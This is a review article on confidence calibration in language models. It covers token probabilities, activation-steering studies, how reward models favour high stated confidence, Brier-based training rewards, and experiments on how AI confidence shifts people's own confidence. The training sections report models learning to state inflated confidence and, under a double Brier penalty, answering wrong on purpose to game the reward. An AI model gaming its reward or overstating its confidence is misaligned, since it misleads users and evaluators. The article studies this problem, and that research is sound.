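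But if ownership inflated the estimate, the estimate should rise after every task. ChatGPT's rose by less than one point after the trivia and the university questions, and Haiku's fell after both. Sanz-Guerrero et al. and Kumaran et al. tested only single answers, so there is no direct evidence that ownership inflates an estimate of a total score.

Xu and colleagues did measure total scores, and GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA most closely resemble a rise in confidence after a poor round. These results show that an estimate can be much higher after answering, but they don't show why. Ownership could be the reason. The match with the sketch game isn't exact, because GPT-4o could see the questions when it estimated without answering, whereas Cash and colleagues' chatbots had seen only the practice questions when they made their first estimate.

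In the debates, as in the sketch game, models gave repeated estimates in one conversation, but the debates had no right answers and the models were trying to win. The experiments on reconsideration and ownership concerned single answers. The explanation that models lack a sense of difficulty also applies to total scores, but it cannot explain an increase in confidence on its own.

Answering can also give a model useful information. In Kale's tests of newer models, confidence in single answers was usually better calibrated after answering than before. Answering may therefore make confidence more or less accurate, depending on how much information the work provides and how strongly the model's estimates are biased towards its own work. To separate these effects, researchers could show a model the same finished set of answers in two chats, labelled as its own in one and as someone else's in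 the other, and ask it to estimate the total score in each.

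## Internal signals of confidence and the effect of training

A model that states too much confidence may still carry a better estimate of its accuracy, and researchers have looked for one in its token probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers, and its internal activity. The first two often contain information that the stated confidence lacks. The evidence from internal activity is less encouraging, because it mostly reveals how confident the model is, not whether it is right.

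### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Anthropic's influential early paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability the model gave to "true", called P(True), was a promising guide to whether the answer was right. It worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts.

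The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they could answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. IK stands for "I know". These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

Later training seems to damage some of this information. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open models, including versions from before and after instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies). The models chose between options A to D, and the researchers compared the probability each model gave its chosen letter with its accuracy. In most model families, calibration was worse after instruction tuning. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for every question, so the probability no longer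 helped identify doubtful answers. Mistral's models were an exception.

Reasoning models differed by company. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral reached one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities were as extreme as those of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced reasoning that covered several options at length, and their probabilities were more spread out. The companies' training methods probably explain the difference, but Müller and colleagues had no access to the details and could not test this.

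In a second experiment, the models wrote long answers to science and maths questions. Their stated confidence clustered at a few high figures and, in the instruction-tuned models, had no relation to accuracy. P(True) was not well calibrated either. Agreement between ten attempts at the same prompt was the only measure that worked. If a model reaches the same answer in seven of ten attempts, this measure gives that answer 70% confidence.

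A model that changes its answer from one attempt to the next but states 95% every time is less certain than it claims. However, it states each figure without access to its other attempts, so it isn't ignoring available information. Measuring agreement between attempts requires running the model several times, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

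A signal that researchers can extract from a model may not affect the model's behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer or abstain. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

The models first had to choose an answer. The researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities, which they rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In another prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale. This may have raised the ratings, because models tend to rate answers more highly when the answers appear as their own. The researchers then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

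GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier token-based confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. A 10-point rise in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

Abstaining did not improve accuracy much, though. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain. Its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the separate set of questions. With that AUROC, a model that answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about would get at least 81% of them right. Either GPT-4o's choices to abstain depended only loosely on its confidence, or its confidence predicted correctness less well on the main questions.

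To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a method called activation steering. They subtracted its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activity on 25 high-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference, at various strengths, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

| | Abstained | Right when it answered |
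|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| No steering | 28.2% | |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

About two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the real answers and the option to abstain. But part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the questions. They counted a question as "high-confidence" if Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, so the difference in activity may reflect willingness to answer as well as belief in the answer.

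In the same study, stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the internal signal, token-based confidence. Each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other. Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Gemma's internal activity just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. The same activity predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as token-based confidence (0.62). The activity therefore contained more information about Gemma's confidence than either measure alone, but no more about its accuracy. This method did not find a hidden, more accurate estimate of Gemma's chances on these questions, though one may exist.

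### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a more general signal of how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

They began with 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only "+1" or "−1" after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they compared Qwen's average activity on the words after the rule was met with its average activity on the words before. The difference is a direction in the network's activity, which they call the value axis. The further Qwen's activity lies along that direction, the higher the "value".

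To test whether value tracks confidence, the researchers had Qwen solve 455 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and asked it 100 times per problem whether its answer was correct. Value measured just before the reply predicted which problems Qwen mostly replied "yes" to, with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering Qwen towards higher value produced more "yes" replies and less backtracking, such as sentences starting with "Wait". When Qwen was asked instead whether its answer was incorrect, the same steering produced fewer "yes" replies, so it did not simply make Qwen more agreeable.

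These tests compare the internal signal with Qwen's own verdict, not with whether the answer was right. A test on 225 programming problems comes closer to measuring accuracy. Value was generally higher for a correct program than for a damaged copy. The gap was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (about 1.05 standard deviations) and second largest when they shortened the variable names to single letters (0.69). Real bugs produced smaller gaps. Because short variable names don't make a program wrong, the axis seems to respond partly to how clear or familiar the code looks.

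Jiang and colleagues also showed that training can shift this signal for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over other words. The preferred word then had the highest value of the available options in 36% of tests, up from 21%. When the researchers told 20 of these models to use their preferred word in names in a program, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they had when steered towards high value. Training can therefore inflate an internal signal of confidence too, so reading the signal directly would not necessarily correct an overconfident stated figure.

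### How training can raise stated confidence

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text. This rewards calibrated token probabilities, because a model that gives 90% to continuations that occur only 70% of the time can improve its predictions by lowering that figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this argument to explain a result from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies that earn a high reward.

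The reward often comes from human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. They took replies that people had either preferred or rejected, and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when people had rejected the reply.

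The data used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores, so this preference probably comes from other features of the text that people liked. The preference lets a language model earn a higher reward by stating high confidence in a bad answer.

Leng and colleagues report that ordinary training on human ratings made calibration worse, but their detailed results are mixed. Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On one set of maths problems, its accuracy rose by 19 points and its ECE fell by 18, so its confidence hardly changed. Mistral 7B's ECE rose in most comparisons, usually by very little.

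The clearest evidence that the reward model contributes to overconfidence comes from a version of the training in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference could act directly on the stated score. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B answering without step-by-step reasoning. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| Training | ECE, CommonsenseQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA | ECE, TruthfulQA |
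|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| With requests for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| With a corrected reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| With an adjusted reward | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The last two rows show the researchers' remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the reply. It then adjusts the reward r using the stated confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

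adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Stating high confidence increases the reward for a reply that scores above the recent average and reduces it for one that scores below. This formula doesn't encourage accurate figures, because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s. A model that expects an above-average reward gains most by stating 100%, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be right. Both remedies lowered ECE but barely changed AUROC, so the model mostly learned to state lower figures without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

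### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Companies also train and select models to do well on tests. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than abstaining. Nine of ten widely used tests they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

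They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right should decline to answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper's figure is two, which doesn't match its formula).

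This argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. When a test counts only right answers, a model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score, so the test doesn't reward stating 95% instead of 60%, or stating an accurate figure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out the opposite risk, that a model trained to reply "I don't know" may withhold answers it does know.

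### A penalty that favours accurate confidence

The Brier score fills the gap left by rewards for correctness. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and states confidence c. A reward of one point for a right answer is worth p on average, whatever c is. The average Brier penalty does depend on c:

average penalty = p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The second term is the same for every c, and the first is zero only when c equals p. With p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.3625 for stating 0.95 and 0.24 for stating 0.6, so an overconfident model can improve its score by lowering its stated confidence to p.

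Used alone, the penalty has a serious flaw. A model can avoid it completely by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the penalty with a reward for correctness:

reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus (c − outcome)²

If the model states its real chance of being correct, p, its average reward is p − p × (1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model gains nothing from a deliberate mistake. With p = 0.6, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.36, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% stated confidence gets 0.

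If the penalty counted double, the average reward would be p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model would then do better on hard questions by being wrong on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards. With the Brier penalty alone, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. With the double penalty, accuracy stayed the same on one set of maths problems but fell almost to zero on another. The most telling result came from a reading test with some of the source passages removed.

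| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness with single Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

As the formula predicts, the largest relative loss was on hard questions. Models trained with such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which the scoring counted as wrong, so some of the lost answers were less harmful than deliberate falsehoods.

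Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that keep the incentive to answer correctly but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, a reading test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information to answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and everyday reasoning.

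| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone left the model stating almost 100% confidence in everything. Its scores on both groups of questions match those of a model that always states 100%, which has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50. Before training, its average confidence was about 93%, judging by its accuracy and ECE. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so the increase was a side effect.

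The same model's token probabilities still gave some indication of which answers were doubtful. The average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on the unfamiliar sets, although these probabilities were also much too high. The model stated near certainty even though its token probabilities could have helped to rank its answers.

The Brier penalty improved calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, stated confidence became about as good as token probabilities at ranking answers, and on unfamiliar questions it became better than them. The penalty did more than Leng and colleagues' remedies, which mostly lowered stated confidence.

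Some of the improvement came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered more. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to just 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Results were similar when Damani and colleagues trained the model on maths problems. On maths tests, ECE was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after training for correctness and 0.10 with the penalty. On unfamiliar subjects, the figures were 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25. They first trained another version on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written with the help of DeepSeek-R1. This lowered ECE on unfamiliar subjects to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% before training.

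An ECE of around 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. When Damani and colleagues asked the trained model the same unfamiliar question several times, it sometimes gave contradictory answers whose confidence figures added up to more than 100%. Leng, Tan and Damani and their colleagues all trained small models, with about eight billion parameters at most, so it is unclear how much the largest models would benefit from such training.

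*ConfTuner* also uses the Brier score, but without reinforcement learning. It trains with a fixed set of figures, but the improvement carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. How well it works in longer, more complex conversations is still unknown. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reinforcement-learning approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Scores in the prompt

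A model can also practice without changes to its network. *REHEARSE* (2025) adapts the credence calibration game, in which players answer questions, state their confidence and receive a score. The model plays on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and a summary of its results is then added to the prompt for later questions.

The game uses a logarithmic score, under which the best strategy is to state the real probability. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 187 points, so an overconfident model's summary shows the problem clearly. In pilot tests, the logarithmic score produced a stronger signal for overconfident models than the alternative scoring rule did, but the two worked similarly for models that were already close to calibrated.

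The game gives more specific feedback than Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, where a failed contract cost a dollar whether the model had stated 60% or 99% confidence. In the game, the size of the loss depends on the stated confidence, so the score carries some information about the model's calibration as well as its accuracy. Unlike training, this feedback can only help while the summary remains in the prompt.

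## How a model's answer and confidence affect the people who see them

Inflated confidence is harmful mainly when someone acts on it. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues showed people answers from three of their overconfident models. The answers made people more accurate but also more overconfident.

### Revising an answer after seeing the model's

Participants came from Prolific, and the main analysis covers 1,161 of the 1,364 who finished. Each answered ten of the 2,000 hand-checked yes/no questions, stated a confidence in each answer, and then could revise both. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw nothing new before revising, another saw a model's answer, and the third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence. For each question, the model was GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 8B, picked at random.

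| What people saw | Accuracy: before → after | Confidence: before → after | Overconfidence: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3 → 4 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 4 → 9 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6 → 15 points |

Seeing only the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and their overconfidence by 4.2, compared with the group that saw nothing new. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. The difference in accuracy between the two groups that saw the answer could be due to chance, but the difference in overconfidence was statistically clear.

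The three models answered about 70% of these questions correctly, so someone who copied every answer would have done as well as either group. The models' average stated confidence was about 92%. People who saw it shifted their own confidence roughly two-thirds of the way to the model's.

The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. Over the ten questions, people in the third group began to give their first answers faster than the others, perhaps because they expected help. Their first answers were also a little less accurate. If they were trying less hard, part of their later gain only made up for the reduced effort. In final accuracy alone, the two groups that saw a model's answer scored about 4 and 5 points higher than the group that didn't.

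### When the person or the model is unsure

People who were unsure at first changed the most. Among answers with below-median initial confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when people saw only the model's answer and by 11.9 points when they also saw its confidence. Overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points, respectively. Sun and colleagues describe people who were already confident as "immovable" because their averages barely changed.

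But those averages combine opposite effects. The next table splits the answers by the person's initial confidence and the model's stated confidence, and gives the change in percentage points relative to people who saw nothing new. "Sure" means above the median for people and above 90% for models.

| | Accuracy: answer only | Overconfidence: answer only | Accuracy: with confidence | Overconfidence: with confidence |
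|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | −3.8 | +18.8 | −2.5 | +22.9 |
| Only the model sure | +15.1 | +0.6 | +21.2 | +8.5 |
| Only the person sure | −4.9 | +7.1 | −3.9 | +4.7 |
| Both sure | +5.1 | −2.0 | +5.6 | +0.5 |

Confident people became about 5 points more accurate when the model's confidence was high and 4 or 5 points less accurate when it wasn't, so they did respond to the model's answers.

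The models were right about 78% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence, and only about 51% of the time otherwise. Users would do best to ignore the less confident answers, but the models often stated 80% to 90% confidence in these, which looks reassuring. People who saw the stated confidence lost about as much accuracy as people who saw only the answers, so it was not an effective warning.

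Human and model confidence were both low in only about 19% of cases. The two were almost unrelated across questions, with a correlation of 0.08. This helped people, because the model's confidence was often high when theirs was low.

### Why better answers can lead to worse decisions

Sun and colleagues argue that people can end up worse off even when a model makes them more accurate. In their theoretical model, a person chooses an answer and then decides how much to invest in a project that pays off only if the answer is right:

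welfare = p × π × e − c(e)

Here p is the real chance of being right, e is the amount invested, π is the payoff per unit invested if right, and c(e) is the cost of investing e. An overconfident person believes the chance is p + b, where b is the overconfidence. They keep investing until the cost of one more unit equals (p + b) × π, which is more than the p × π that unit returns on average.

In an invented example, each hour of work adds $10 to the payoff if the answer is right. The first hour costs $6.00, the second $7.50, the third $8.00 and the fourth $9.00. The first two rows use rounded accuracy and confidence figures from the group that saw both the model's answer and its confidence.

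| | Accuracy | Confidence | Hours worked | Expected profit | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's answer | 62% | 69% | 1 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| After | 70% | 85% | 3 | $4.00 | −$0.50 |
| After, with calibrated confidence | 70% | 70% | 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

At 85% confidence, an hour seems to be worth $8.50, so the person works three hours. But each hour is really worth $7.00, so the person loses money on the second and third. The person is right more often than before but earns less.

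For someone who is already overconfident, higher accuracy can do this even if overconfidence stays the same. A small increase in accuracy changes welfare at this rate:

π × (e − b × e′)

The term e′ measures how strongly investment responds to confidence. Higher accuracy makes existing investment more valuable but also leads people to overinvest more. If people respond strongly enough, the second effect is larger.

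Whether a loss occurs depends on the costs. If the cost of each extra unit rises in a straight line from zero, so that c(e) = e² / 2, the formula simplifies:

welfare = π² × (p² − b²) / 2

With the same group's average figures, p² − b² rises from 0.39 to 0.47, so this person would be better off after seeing the model's answer and confidence. The argument therefore shows only that harm is possible. Participants in the experiment made no such investments.

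### What people infer from wording and length

Most chatbot users see an explanation but no confidence figure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini for short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

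The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities (P(True) for the short answers), which the participants never saw.

| | AUROC of the model's token probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' explanations conveyed little of the information in their token probabilities, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the answers.

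In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers had the models begin each explanation by saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length, from a bare statement of the answer to a full explanation. People were more confident in an answer when the model said it was more sure. Their confidence also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

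### Confidence attributed to machines

People may also assume that a machine is confident before they read anything it writes. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as a person or a machine but matched the two for accuracy and speed.

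| Task | Participants | Machine's apparent confidence | Person's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, with human-like timing | 113 | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a faint pattern, with fast, regular timing | 109 | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with the machine called an algorithm, not a robot | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 59 | 63 | 59 |
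| Naming the emotion on a face | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The difference disappeared for emotions, which suggested that people attribute more confidence to machines on tasks where they expect machines to be good. To test this, the researchers first showed 57 people two algorithms, one 79% accurate and the other 54% accurate. When the algorithms then performed equally well, people still rated the previously more accurate one as more confident (59 compared with 55). Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect the ratings, although this difference was smaller than most of the differences between machines and people.

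These beliefs also affected behaviour. In another experiment, 52 people made their own choice and then received advice. When the advice disagreed with their choice, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm.

None of these experiments used a language model, and people can think a machine seems confident without thinking it's right. But participants also rated the machine as more competent on every task except naming emotions. This could help explain why people in Sun and colleagues' experiment became much more confident after seeing only a model's answer.

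### Higher scores and even higher estimates

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people answered before seeing the model's answer. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) instead studied people who could use AI while they worked. In its first study, 246 participants solved 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Its second study had 452 participants.

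In the first study in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about 3 points above a baseline for people without AI on a 20-problem test, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points, or 20 percentage points. The Dunning-Kruger effect was weaker or absent among people using AI. One possible reason is that people normally judge their skill partly by what they produce, and AI lets a novice produce work that looks like an expert's.

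*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that most users sent ChatGPT only one prompt per question, often copying in the question and accepting the reply. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated their performance more. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so participants had a reason to be careful.

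People often overestimate their scores on hard tests even without help, so measuring how much AI contributed to the 4-point overestimate requires a comparison with people who solve the same problems alone.

### Whether a calibrated figure helps

In Bittel's announcement of the chatbot study, Cash suggested that people with an important question ask the chatbot how confident it is in its answer. This advice carries a risk, since Sun and colleagues found that people became more overconfident when they saw inflated confidence figures. But their experiment did not include calibrated figures, so it can't show whether those would have helped.

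Steyvers and colleagues came closer to testing this. They kept only the responses from their second experiment in which the wording matched the model's token probability, such as "not sure" when the probability was low. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation that reused existing responses and expressed confidence in words instead of numbers, so it doesn't show how people would react to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

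Matching the wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own choices on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They usually knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning may be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

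Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that little research has compared the effects of well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence figures. A direct test would repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment and add a group that sees corrected figures, such as 51% where the model stated 85%.

### How everyday use differs

Most of these experiments used short questions with one right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a more ordinary task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them advice from GPT-4. The researchers had removed one important step from each piece of advice.

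People asked for the advice on 81% of the events, and their plans were often close copies of it. Plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in an ideal plan, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But only 15% of the plans made with advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of those made without it. People chose whether to take the advice, so those who declined it may have been better planners to begin with. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and the advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

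Even here, participants couldn't write their own prompts or ask follow-up questions. Everyday users can do both and can check other sources, although the Aalto-led study suggests that many people accept the first reply. Everyday users also choose what to ask, whereas Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Their participants therefore probably saw more wrong answers than most users do.

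All these studies also used old models. Current models are more accurate, so following their answers should lead to fewer mistakes, and some of the added confidence would be justified. But people may check a model less often when it is usually right, and so miss more of its remaining errors.

None of the experiments followed people for weeks or months, during which they might learn when to trust a model. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, the extra confidence people attributed to the robot shrank as they watched more of its choices. However, those participants received regular feedback on their ratings, which chatbot users rarely get.
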